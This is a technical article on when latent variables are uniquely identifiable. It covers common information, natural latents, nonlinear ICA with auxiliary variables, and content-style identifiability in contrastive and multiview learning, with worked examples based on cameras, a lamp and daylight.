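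In the room, readings 1 and 2 of both cameras form one component and readings 3 and 4 form the other, so the common part is the state of the lamp. The entropy of the common part is called the Gács–Körner common information. It is also the highest rate at which two people who each see one observable can extract the same random bits without communicating. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) defines this rate so that the two people may work with long series of observations and accept a small uncertainty per observation. Even then, they can't extract more than the common part contains.

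The common part may fail to mediate. Suppose that daylight, which is dim or bright with equal probability, now influences both cameras. Each camera usually gives the lower of its two possible readings in dim daylight and the higher one in bright daylight, but independently gives the other reading about 14.6% of the time. The two cameras then record different levels within the pair a quarter of the time. In the table, the diagonal probabilities become 3/16 and the other non-zero ones become 1/16.

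The same pairs of readings can still occur, so the graph and the common part don't change. But the lamp no longer explains all the dependence between the two cameras' readings. When the lamp is off, a reading of 2 on the first camera raises the probability of a 2 on the second from 1/2 to 3/4.

### What mediation gives by itself

Mediators also always exist, and there are usually a great many. For discrete variables, Boege describes constructing one by writing the joint table as a weighted average of tables in which X1 and X2 are independent, and letting the latent record which of these tables the observation came from. Every such decomposition gives a mediator. In the room with daylight, the lamp and the daylight together form a mediator, and X1 alone, X2 alone and the pair (X1, X2) are also mediators.

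None of these mediators is the smallest, meaning one that every other mediator determines. X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so a smallest mediator would have to be a function of X1 and also a function of X2. It would then be redundant and therefore natural, so a smallest mediator exists only when a natural latent does.

In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed a different way of choosing a mediator. His method, as *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) explains, considers all latents Λ that make X1 and X2 conditionally independent and minimises I(X1,X2;Λ), the information that Λ carries about the two observables together. The minimum, called Wyner's common information, equals the rate of shared random bits that two separate devices need for one to generate X1 and the other X2 with the correct joint distribution.

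Wyner's simplest mediator is the one that carries the fewest bits about the observables, but other mediators don't always determine it. In the room with daylight, the lamp and the daylight together form such a simplest mediator, carrying about 1.61 bits. The first camera's reading is also a mediator, but it doesn't determine the daylight because the camera sometimes departs from the rule.

| | Exposures independent | Both cameras affected by daylight |
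|---|---|---|
| Common part | Lamp, 1 bit | Lamp, 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1.19 bits |
| Simplest mediator | Lamp, 1 bit | Lamp and daylight, 1.61 bits |
| Natural latent | Lamp | None |

The common part always has at most as many bits as the mutual information, and a mediator always has at least as many. According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), each of the two common informations equals the mutual information exactly when the common part mediates. So if either one equals the mutual information, the other does too, and the common part is a natural latent.

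Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, describe a function that connects Wyner's quantity and the Gács–Körner quantity. It uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between a function of X1 and a function of X2. For a limit β, the function gives the least information a latent must carry so that, given any value of the latent, the maximal correlation is at most β. At β = 0, the latent has to be a mediator, and the function equals Wyner's quantity. As β approaches 1 from below, the latent only has to remove perfect correlation, and the function approaches the Gács–Körner quantity. A natural latent exists when removing the perfect correlation removes all the dependence between X1 and X2.

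### When a natural latent exists

A redundant latent imposes a deterministic constraint on the observables, f1(X1) = f2(X2). Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of such a constraint. The constraint can be trivial, with f1 and f2 constant, in which case X1 and X2 must be independent.

Only one candidate needs checking, because a natural latent is the largest redundant latent and must therefore be the common part. The check has two steps:

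1. Reorder the rows and columns of the joint table so that each connected component becomes a block, with zeros everywhere outside the blocks.
2. Check that X1 and X2 are independent within every block.

The second step uses any two rows and two columns that meet in at least three non-zero entries. Let α and β be the entries in the upper row, and γ and δ those in the lower row. Csirmaz shows that an exact natural latent is impossible if αδ ≠ βγ for even one such choice. In the first table, both products are 1/64 for every choice. With daylight, one product in the upper left block is 9/256 and the other is 1/256, so there is no exact natural latent.

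This condition is strict. If every pair of readings has a nonzero probability, the whole table is a single block and the common part is a constant. A natural latent then exists only if the observables are independent, in which case it contains no information. An informative exact natural latent therefore requires some combinations of readings to be impossible. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate, and present the exact case mainly as a guide to them.

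### A gas, a Markov chain and a die

In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, the observables could be the detailed states of two small regions some distance apart. Measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell expect the chaotic motion of the molecules to make the detailed states approximately independent given the temperature, which would give approximate mediation. The temperature would then be an approximate natural latent.

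The example assumes that the regions depend on each other only through temperature. If the amount of gas in the container were also unknown, each region would reveal the density too. Temperature alone would no longer mediate between the regions, and the natural latent would have to include both quantities. If the regions touched, molecules near the boundary would create dependence that neither quantity explains.

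A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. In some chains, one part of the state almost never changes over a certain period, while the rest retains almost no information about its initial value. If X1 is the state at the start of that period and X2 the state at the end, Wentworth and Lorell expect the conserved part to be an approximate natural latent.

An exact version has four states, numbered 1 to 4. At each step, the chain moves with equal probability to either state of the pair it is in, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. If every starting state is equally likely, the joint distribution of the present and next states is the first table above. The pair never changes, so it is the conserved part, and it is also the natural latent.

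The rolls of a die with unknown bias show why the choice of observables matters. The rolls are independent given the bias, but a single roll reveals very little about it. If X1 is the first 500 rolls and X2 is the next 500, each gives approximately the same estimate of the bias, so a fairly coarse version of the bias is approximately redundant.

### Redundancy across more than two observables

With many observables, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that Λ can still be computed after any one observable is removed. The bias of the die nearly satisfies this when each of the 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, since any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate. With two observables, the strong and weak forms are the same, because removing one leaves only the other.

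The weak and strong forms of redundancy can give different answers in the exact case. Let X1 and X2 be fair coin tosses, and let X3 record whether they differ. Any two of these variables determine the third, so the triple is redundant in the weak sense. It also mediates, because knowing it leaves nothing uncertain. But each variable alone gives no information about either of the others, so only a constant is redundant in the strong sense. A constant doesn't mediate here, so there is no natural latent in the strong sense.

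Wentworth and Lorell state their 2025 theorem for the strong form, but a short argument extends the exact result to the weak form. Given a value of the mediator, all the observables are independent, so any combination of individually possible values can occur. Any such combination can therefore be turned into any other by changing one observable at a time. A weakly redundant latent keeps its value at every step, because the unchanged observables determine it. It therefore has only one possible value for each value of the mediator, and the uniqueness argument works as before.

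Strong redundancy is also hard to satisfy when some information is shared by only a few of the observables. If only two of three cameras can see a clock, the clock's reading isn't redundant over all three, yet it may be needed for mediation. A related theory, condensation, handles such cases by giving different groups of observables their own latents.

### Latents with some randomness of their own

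The redundancy condition used so far is deterministic, because each observable fixes the exact value of the latent. Earlier work on natural latents used a stochastic version, which requires only

I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0 and I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0.

Under the stochastic conditions, someone who has seen one observable learns nothing more about Λ from the other, but may still be uncertain about its value. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but not every stochastic one is deterministic. For example, the state of the lamp combined with the toss of a coin in another building mediates and meets both stochastic conditions, but it isn't deterministic because neither picture shows how the coin landed.

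Stochastic natural latents are not unique up to relabelling, because the lamp alone is also one and doesn't determine the coin. However, they all carry the same information about the observables. By a theorem that Boege calls the double Markov property, any latent that meets the two stochastic conditions is independent of both observables given the common part.

Csirmaz gives a short argument for this. The first condition makes the probability distribution of Λ given (x1, x2) the same for all possible pairs in a row of the table, and the second makes it the same for all possible pairs in a column. Any two possible pairs in a block are connected by steps along rows and columns, so the distribution is the same throughout the block. Λ can therefore be informative about the observables only through the block's label.

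If Λ also mediates, the common part must mediate too. By the main theorem, Λ determines the common part. Given the common part, the rest of Λ is independent of the observables, so the observables have the same joint distribution conditional on the common part as they do conditional on Λ. Since they are independent of each other given Λ, they are also independent given the common part. This confirms the statement in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that, in the exact case, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The approximate version is much harder to prove.

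### What the theorem assumes

For Alice's natural latent to be a function of Bob's latent, four things must hold between them.

Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to model the same observables, X1 and X2, but allow them to disagree about anything else.

They must also divide those observables in the same way. In the example of two coin tosses, X1 and X2, and a record of whether they differ, X3, suppose the two observables are X1 and the pair (X2, X3). The natural latent is then X1, since the pair determines it. If the observables are instead X3 and the pair (X1, X2), the natural latent is X3. These two latents are independent of each other, even though the data are identical. A natural latent is therefore unique only for a particular division, which the theorem doesn't specify. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't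 require this.

Alice's and Bob's models must also predict the same joint distribution of X1 and X2. If Bob's model allowed the two cameras to show the lamp in different states, f1(X1) and f2(X2) could differ, and Alice's latent would have no single meaning in his model.

Finally, Bob's latent must mediate under his own model. If he let the first picture influence the second directly, his latent could omit the lamp and the model would still predict both pictures correctly. Requiring the latent to include everything the pictures share rules this out.

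Otherwise Bob's latents are unrestricted in number and form. They may be dependent on one another and may contain details that no picture reveals, so the mixing function needn't be invertible. The agents also don't need to agree on a causal graph, because a latent that causes both observables can satisfy the same mediation condition as one that lies on a causal path from X1 to X2. In the Markov chain, for example, the earlier state influences the later one, and no separate cause acts on both.

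The guarantee holds in only one direction unless Bob's latent is also natural. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when both agents use natural latents, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world those latents are defined.

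## What does an auxiliary variable add?

Nonlinear ICA usually works with one undivided observation, so it can't use redundancy to make its latents unique. A learner can instead use an auxiliary variable u recorded with every observation, such as the hour when the light sensors took the reading. The hour changes the distribution of the latents but isn't one of them.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the latents are independent given u:

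p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) · p₂(z₂ | u) · … · pₙ(zₙ | u), and X = f(Z).

The mixing function f can be any smooth, invertible function, but it must be the same for every u.

In the room, clouds make the daylight vary widely at noon, when the lamp is mostly off. In the evening, the lamp varies more. The daylight and the lamp may be independent within any one hour, but they are dependent over the whole day because people switch the lamp on when it gets dark. In this respect, the assumption is weaker than that of ordinary ICA, which would require them to be independent over the whole day.

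The Darmois construction still produces false independent latents from the readings of a single hour. But if a learner applies the ranks computed from the noon readings to the evening readings, the results will generally be dependent. A learner who must find one f for all hours can therefore reject the false latents. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their review that each additional time segment adds its own independence constraints.

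### Two segments and a rotation

A linear example shows the effect in numbers. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent Gaussians with mean zero, and let the mixing be a rotation by 45 degrees:

X1 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2 and X2 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2.

The learner knows that the mixing is a rotation but doesn't know its angle. The auxiliary variable is a label that indicates which of two segments of the recording a sample comes from.

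In segment one, both latents have variance 1, so the covariance matrix of the observables is the identity matrix whatever the rotation angle. This segment therefore gives no information about the rotation.

In segment two, Z1 still has variance 1 but Z2 has variance 4. Each observable now has variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The covariance matrix is

[[2.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 2.5]].

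The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1, and (−1, 1)/√2, with variance 4. Projecting the data onto them gives (X1 + X2)/√2 = Z1 and (X2 − X1)/√2 = Z2, which recovers the latents up to order and sign.

The variances of the latents have to change by different factors. If both had risen to 4, the covariance matrix in segment two would be four times the identity and the angle would still be unknown. When the mixing is linear but not a rotation, the learner can also use segment one, by rescaling the data so that its covariance matrix in that segment is the identity. The learner then has only a rotation left to determine from segment two.

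### How subtraction removes the Jacobian

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, extended this idea to nonlinear mixing, and Khemakhem and colleagues later generalised the result. Both assume that each latent follows an exponential family, a type of distribution with the form

p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Nᵢ(u) · exp[Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)].

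The functions T are the sufficient statistics. They are the same for every value of u, while their weights λ change with u. N(u) makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian with mean zero and a changing variance, k = 1, the statistic is z² and its weight is −1/(2 × variance). If the mean changes as well, k = 2 and the statistics are z and z².

The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of X for every u. An observation x has latents z in one model and z′ in the other.

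1. **Write out the log density.** In the first model, log p(x | u) is the sum of all the terms Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)λᵢⱼ(u) and log Qᵢ(zᵢ), minus the terms log Nᵢ(u), plus log |det J(x)|. Here J is the Jacobian of f⁻¹, and its determinant accounts for the way f stretches space.
2. **Subtract a baseline.** Choose one value u₀ and subtract log p(x | u₀). The Jacobian term and the Q terms depend on x but not on u, so they cancel. This leaves the sum of Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)[λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)], plus a constant.
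3. **Repeat for nk other values of u.** The second model must give the same differences. Stacking the equations gives LᵀT(z) = L′ᵀT′(z′) + b, where T(z) lists all nk statistics and the columns of L contain the changes in their weights.
4. **Solve for the statistics.** If L is invertible, then T(z) = A T′(z′) + c for some matrix A and vector c.

Khemakhem and colleagues also show that A is invertible. The data therefore determine the sufficient statistics up to an affine map, however nonlinear f is. Their theorem allows additive noise from a known distribution, and the proof removes this noise in an extra first step. But with noise, the data determine only a probability distribution over the latents behind each observation, not their exact values.

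The proof requires nk + 1 distinct values of u, one of them as the baseline. L is invertible when the changes in the weights are linearly independent. Khemakhem and colleagues give an example with two Gaussian latents whose variances are u and u². Any three different positive values of u are enough in this example.

The linear example needed only two segments, but a nonlinear f can require the third. The following construction, which is not in these papers, shows why. Suppose both variances start at 1 and rise by different factors. Two segments give only one equation, which fixes a weighted sum of Z1² and Z2². The points where this sum has a given value form an ellipse. A smooth map can move points around these ellipses at speeds that preserve the density in segment one. It also preserves the density in segment two, because the ratio of the two densities is constant along each ellipse. Such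 a map mixes the latents, but a nonlinear f can undo the mixing, so the data stay the same. A third segment can supply a second weighted sum, and the two sums determine Z1² and Z2².

### From an affine map to separate latents

The matrix A could still mix the statistics of different latents. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that it does not if each latent has at least two statistics and some smoothness conditions hold. If each latent has only one statistic, they require that statistic to be non-monotonic, meaning that it both rises and falls.

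The statistic z² illustrates the second case. Suppose that

z₁² = a z₁′² + b z₂′² + c.

The left side reaches its minimum everywhere on the curve z₁ = 0. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at the point z₁′ = z₂′ = 0. If either weight were negative, the right side would have no minimum. One of the weights must therefore be zero, so z₁ depends on only one of the new latents.

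The argument fails for Gaussian latents if u changes only their means, because the statistic, z itself, is monotonic. When the variances are all 1, the latents form a round cloud in each segment, and only its centre changes between segments. Rotating the latents and the centres together gives another valid model, so no number of segments can identify the axes.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also prove a theorem that doesn't assume an exponential family. It uses the first and second derivatives of each latent's log density, which give 2n numbers at every point. The theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u, one of them a baseline, such that the 2n vectors of changes from the baseline are linearly independent. Exponential families with k = 1 can't meet this condition, because their changes have at most n independent directions, so they need the separate proof above.

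| How u changes the n latents | Values of u required | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, only the means change | n + 1 | An affine map, which can mix the latents |
| Gaussian, only the variances change | n + 1 | Order and element-wise rescaling |
| Gaussian, means and variances change | 2n + 1 | Order and element-wise rescaling |
| No assumed family | 2n + 1 | Order and element-wise rescaling |

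### Three ways to learn the latents

An ideal classifier computes the same differences between log densities that appear in the proof. In **time-contrastive learning**, Hyvärinen and Morioka divide a time series into segments and train a neural network to predict which segment each data point came from. With unlimited data and a perfect classifier, the last hidden layer gives the sufficient statistics up to an affine map. Linear ICA can then separate these statistics if they are also independent over the whole time series.

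In simulations with 20 latents, this method recovered the statistics reasonably well after nonlinear mixing, while three other methods failed. Its accuracy improved with more segments and fell with more layers in the mixing network.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proposed **generalized contrastive learning**, in which a network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled. The ideal output is log p(x | u) − log p(x), and the Jacobian cancels here too. The network must express its output as a sum with one term per learned feature, each depending only on that feature and u. If the 2n + 1 condition holds and the features together are an invertible function of x, they are the latents up to order and element-wise rescaling. The method can use a continuous u, such as time, without dividing it into segments. In simulations, it performed about as well as time-contrastive learning.

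The **identifiable variational autoencoder** of Khemakhem and colleagues learns a complete generative model. Unlike in an ordinary variational autoencoder, the distribution of the latents depends on the auxiliary variable u. In a simulation with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 observations, the learned latents had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones. Three autoencoders that did not use u failed to recover the true latents.

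They also constructed a case in which time-contrastive learning fails. The mean of one observable differed so much across segments that the classifier could tell them apart from that observable alone. Because the data were finite, it became accurate without separating the latents. The identifiable autoencoder avoided this problem because it has to model the whole distribution of X.

Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published version of their paper that the theorem also covered discrete observations. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that identifiability may still be possible. The difficulty is that f can't be injective if it maps continuous latents to a few discrete values.

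### What can serve as u

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner suggest using the time, the previous observation, a class label, the position of an image patch, or the sound accompanying a picture as the auxiliary variable. The review adds the identity of a patient or the country in an international study. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) likewise treats a grouping label as an auxiliary variable, with the label indicating which trajectories come from the same physical system.

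The latents must be independent given u, whichever auxiliary variable u is chosen. The hour does not meet this condition when a lamp responds to daylight, because a dark cloud at noon dims the daylight and makes the lamp brighter.

A function of X can't normally serve as u either. Suppose X1 = Z1 + Z2 and the learner sets u = X1. Given u, the latents satisfy Z1 = u − Z2, so they are completely dependent. If such a choice worked, it would identify the latents from X alone, which the Darmois construction rules out.

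The mixing function must also stay the same, which can be hard to ensure in real recordings. Hyvärinen and Morioka applied time-contrastive learning to magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. When they trained one classifier to distinguish the segments of all sessions, it mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions, so they gave each session its own final layer and shared the rest of the network. The resulting features were better than those of the other methods at predicting whether volunteers in a separate task were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. The features were therefore useful, but we can't check whether they were the true latents because the true latents are unknown.

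### When u changes the latents too little

A latent whose distribution never changes does not affect the differences between log densities. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that time-contrastive learning can still recover the latents whose distributions do change, while leaving out the rest.

The auxiliary variable may also have too few values. With ten latents, the general theorem requires 21 values, each a separate domain such as a hospital or a type of image. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by also assuming that each latent affects only some of the observables. When a group of m latents affects one set of observables but not another, 2m + 1 sufficiently varied domains are enough to separate the latents within the group. Two such latents need only five domains, however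 many latents there are in total. With fewer than 2m + 1, the theory guarantees only that the group can be recovered as a block.

Finally, the changes may be real but too small to measure. If the variances in segment two of the linear example were 1 and 1.02, instead of 1 and 4, the covariance between the observables would be only −0.01. With 10,000 observations, its standard error would also be about 0.01, so the estimated eigenvectors could point in almost any direction. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes unlimited data.

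### A separate auxiliary variable for each source

Many recordings come without a suitable label. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, object that earlier methods often require information about a hidden process, such as when it switches states. Their own method instead uses each latent's dependence on its own values at other times or places. Their theorem also allows noise with an unknown distribution.

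*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) uses these other values as the auxiliary variable. To predict a source's value at time t, the method uses that source's values at all other times, so each source has its own auxiliary variable. The sources are "self-sufficient" if knowing the other sources would not improve this prediction. The learner doesn't observe the auxiliary variables directly and has to recover them along with the sources.

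Liu's proof removes the Jacobian term by differentiating the log density with respect to one source at time t and a different source at another time. The term depends only on the values at time t, so its derivative is zero. If the sources differ enough in how they depend on their own values at other times, the learner recovers them up to order and element-wise rescaling. But if two Gaussian sources behave identically after rescaling, any rotation of them also gives sources that each depend only on their own values at other times, so the data aren't enough to separate the original two.

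When every combination of values has positive density, self-sufficiency is equivalent to the sources being independent as whole sequences. Lamp and daylight would not satisfy this, since both vary with the time of day. Liu's method needs no label, but when the hour is available, using it as a label allows the latents to be dependent over the whole day.

### Comparison with natural latents

These papers don't discuss natural latents, but we can check the two conditions directly. We treat X and u as two observables and assume no noise.

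Z satisfies mediation because it determines X, so u provides no further information about X once Z is known. But Z satisfies only half of the redundancy condition, because X determines Z through f⁻¹ and u does not determine Z. In segment two of the linear example, Z2 can take any value. Z is therefore not a natural latent over X and u.

In the exponential-family model, no other informative latent is natural either. The same observations are possible for every value of u, so the common part of X and u is constant.

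Mediation alone can't explain why Z is unique, since X itself and the Darmois latents also mediate between X and u.

A weaker uniqueness result holds without assuming independent latents. Among the mediators that can be computed from X, one is the smallest, meaning that all the others determine it. This mediator is a minimal sufficient statistic, the list of differences log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) for all values of u. When L is invertible, the list contains the same information as the statistics T(Z). In the two-segment example it is 3Z2²/8 plus a constant (using natural logarithms), so it reveals the size of Z2 but nothing about Z1, whose distribution is the same in both segments. The list isn't the smallest of all mediators, because u is also a mediator and doesn't determine the list.

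Recovering Z1 and Z2 separately also requires assuming that any competing model has the same number of latents, makes them independent given u, and uses one mixing function for all values of u. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem imposes none of these restrictions on Bob's model. If Bob explains the sensor readings with three latents instead of two, or with latents that remain dependent within each hour, the ICA theorems do not guarantee that his latents match Alice's.

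In return, the auxiliary variable needs to carry much less information about the latents than an observable does in the natural latent theorem. The hour gives only a rough idea of the lamp's brightness, but readings from enough different hours can still separate lamplight from daylight.

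## When do several views fix what they share?

A second photograph of the room reveals much more about the lamp than the hour of the day does. Suppose the two cameras are the same model, so that one mixing function f produces both pictures:

X1 = f(C, S1) and X2 = f(C, S2).

C is the content, here the state of the room. S1 and S2 are the styles, such as each camera's exposure, which may differ between the views. The learner sees many pairs of pictures and tries to recover C.

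Much of the interest in this problem comes from systems that make their own second view. In data augmentation, a program crops a photograph or changes its colours, and a network learns to give similar outputs for the original and altered versions. Such networks often learn to recognise objects well without labels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed that this happens because, under certain assumptions, the network recovers the content and discards the style.

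### The content and style theorem

The learner trains an encoder g, which turns each picture into n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of content latents. The encoder has to minimise

E‖g(X1) − g(X2)‖² − H(g(X1)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for the two views, so it is zero when the outputs always agree. The second term rewards outputs with high entropy. Because the outputs are continuous, H is the differential entropy, which uses an integral in place of a sum. It reaches its maximum, zero, when the outputs are uniformly distributed. Without the entropy term, an encoder that gave every picture the same output would be a perfect solution.

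The theorem concerns smooth encoders and unlimited data. Every encoder that minimises the objective recovers the content as a block, so g(X) = h(C) for some invertible function h. The proof has three steps:

1. **A perfect solution exists.** An encoder could compute the content from the picture and then apply the Darmois construction, which turns the content latents into independent uniform variables. Its outputs would agree across views and have maximum entropy. Any other minimiser must do equally well on both terms.
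2. **The output does not depend on style.** Suppose it did depend on one style latent. Then, in some region, the output would rise or fall steadily with that latent. Since the latent sometimes changes between views, some pairs would have different outputs, which contradicts step 1.
3. **The output keeps all the content.** Roughly, a smooth function that folded the content over on itself would produce an infinite density along the fold. The output is uniform, so the function can't fold and must be invertible.

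The function h can still mix the chair's position with the lamp's brightness, so the theorem doesn't separate the individual content latents.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also proved two variants. In one, the learner fits a full generative model to the pairs. In the other, the encoder is invertible by design, so it can't lose information and needs no entropy term. Only its first n outputs have to agree across views.

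### What the theorem assumes

The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. Each picture then determines all the latents that produced it, so a chair hidden behind a table in one picture would violate the assumption.

The learner must also know the number of content latents. In simulations, an encoder with too few outputs learned a mixture of some of the content, and one with too many encoded style in the spare outputs because this increased the entropy.

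Finally, every style latent must have a positive probability of changing between views, though the style latents don't all have to change in the same pair. When one changes, its new value must be able to fall anywhere within some range around the old one.

The theorem allows the latents to be dependent. The content latents may depend on one another, and content may influence style, as when a bright lamp causes a camera to use a shorter exposure. The new style may also depend on the old one.

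How the views arise therefore determines what counts as content. If both cameras always used the same type of film as each other, either colour or black and white, the type of film would be content even though it is not a property of the room. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution in areas such as medical imaging, where a badly chosen augmentation could make a network discard something important.

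### A search for the largest redundant latent

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' objective closely matches one half of the theory of natural latents, although they do not discuss that theory. When the first term is zero, g(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1, which is the redundancy condition. Among the encoders that satisfy it, the entropy term favours the one that keeps the most information.

*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) defines the common part of two observables in the same way, as the highest-entropy variable that is a function of each. So the content should be the common part of the two views.

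The graph from the discrete case shows why the assumption about style makes this true. Two pictures are linked if they can occur as a pair, and linked pictures always have the same content. Because each style latent can change by small amounts, a chain of links connects any picture to every other picture with the same content. Each connected component therefore contains all the pictures with one particular content, and its label is that content. This is only a sketch for continuous latents, and step 2 of the proof gives the rigorous argument.

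Whether the encoder's output matches the common part depends on the number of outputs. An encoder with a single output could reach the maximum differential entropy by recording only the lamp's brightness. An encoder with n outputs can't reach the maximum by recording fewer than n latents, because a smooth function of so few latents can't fill an n-dimensional cube.

If the mixing function f is invertible, the content can be computed from either view by applying f⁻¹ and dropping the style, so it is redundant by assumption. The theorem therefore shows how to find a redundant latent, but not that an informative one exists.

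Kleinman and colleagues built a variational autoencoder to estimate the common part from data, with one set of latents for shared information and another for information unique to each view. One penalty keeps the shared latents computed from the two views close together. The unique latents also carry a heavier penalty, which discourages the model from storing shared information there. In one test, pairs of pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes differed in the colours of the floor, wall and object. The model correctly assigned the colours to the unique latents and the remaining factors to the shared ones. Their guarantee, like the content theorem, covers the shared block as a whole and not the separate factors within it.

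### Experiments with content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem in 2021 on simulated data with five content latents and five style latents. They used contrastive learning, in which the encoder learns to match each observation with its true partner among many other observations. With enough of these others, this approximates the objective above.

They then tried to predict the true latents from the encoder's output and measured R², the share of a latent's variation that the prediction explains. For content, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. For style, it was at most 0.07 when all the latents were independent, 0.37 when latents within each block were dependent, and 0.80 when content also influenced style.

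A high score for style does not necessarily mean that the encoder failed. If content influences style, the style can be partly predicted from the content. And if the content variables depend on each other, the encoder needs fewer outputs to represent them, which leaves some free for style.

The second experiment used rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. The researchers altered either the images or the latents that produced them, then measured how well the encoder's output revealed the object's type and the background colour.

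| How the views differed | Object type (accuracy) | Background colour (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Latent positions changed directly | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Latent colours changed directly | 1.00 | 0.00 |

None of these changes turns one type of object into another, so the type should count as content in every row. But with small crops alone, the accuracy was no better than guessing among seven types. The encoder had learned the background colour, which the crops left unchanged and was apparently easier to use. Cropping and colour distortion together removed this shortcut.

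The theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because it assumes unlimited data, a perfectly trained encoder and the right number of outputs. Altering an image can also introduce variation that the original latents can't describe. Colour distortion, for example, created colour combinations that the renderer would never produce.

### Different kinds of sensor

Natural latent theory allows the observables to be of different kinds, such as a picture and a sound recording. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the content theorem to this case. Each view has its own mixing function and encoder, and may also have latents that do not affect the other view, such as background noise in a microphone. Under otherwise similar assumptions, both encoders recover the content as a block.

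In simulations by Daunhawer and colleagues, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for content and 0.00 for the latents specific to one sensor. They also trained encoders on pairs of images and written descriptions. Encoders with at least three or four outputs captured the object's shape and position well. But the text encoder also captured the description's phrasing, with an accuracy of 48–80%, although phrasing has no counterpart in the image. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous latents.

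They also found that an encoder with spare outputs can include any factor the views share, even one they share only partly. This can happen because the contrastive objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between the encodings, and mutual information includes partial dependence. A strict redundancy condition would exclude a factor that agrees in most pairs but not all.

For the same reason, the assumption that paired views share exactly the same content is easily violated. A measurement error or a blocked view makes the content differ in some pairs, and Daunhawer and colleagues note that content and style then become harder to distinguish.

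### When the shared part is a natural latent

*Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (Lyu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger assumption about the latents that the views don't share, which it calls private. It assumes that the shared part and the two private parts are all independent of one another.

The shared part is then an exact natural latent. It is redundant because the mixing functions are invertible, and it mediates because, once it is known, only the independent private parts remain. Their paper does not use these terms, but both conditions follow from its model.

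One method looks for features of the two views that are as highly correlated as possible. Each feature must have mean zero and variance one, and features of the same view must be uncorrelated so that the method doesn't learn the same feature more than once. With unlimited data, the method recovers the part the views share up to an invertible function.

Lyu and colleagues also recover each view's private part as a block, by requiring the learned private features to be independent of the shared ones. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not guarantee that the private parts can be recovered.

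### Recovery without mediation

The content theorem doesn't require the independence that Lyu and colleagues assume. The following example, which is not from these papers, shows what happens without that independence.

Let the styles S1 and S2 be standard Gaussians that are independent of the content and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The cameras might share a power supply, for instance, whose voltage affects both exposures. Given the content, each picture still contains some information about the other:

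I(X1;X2|C) = I(S1;S2) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.21 bits.

The content therefore does not mediate. But the assumptions of the content theorem still hold, since the second exposure can take any value regardless of the first. So an encoder that minimises the objective recovers C.

No exact natural latent exists in this case, because the only candidate is the common part, C, which leaves 0.21 bits of dependence unexplained.

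Even so, every mediator determines C, because Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem requires only that C be redundant. Its proof also works for continuous variables, since two independent variables that are always equal must be constant.

We can check this with a particular mediator. Write the styles as

S1 = (W + E1)/√2 and S2 = (W + E2)/√2,

where W, E1 and E2 are independent standard Gaussians and W represents the voltage. The pair (C, W) mediates between the pictures, and it plainly determines C.

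If Alice uses C as her latent, she can therefore be sure that Bob's latent determines it. But C does not fully explain why the two pictures are related. Her model would need W, or something equivalent, to account for the correlated exposures, and neither picture reveals W exactly.

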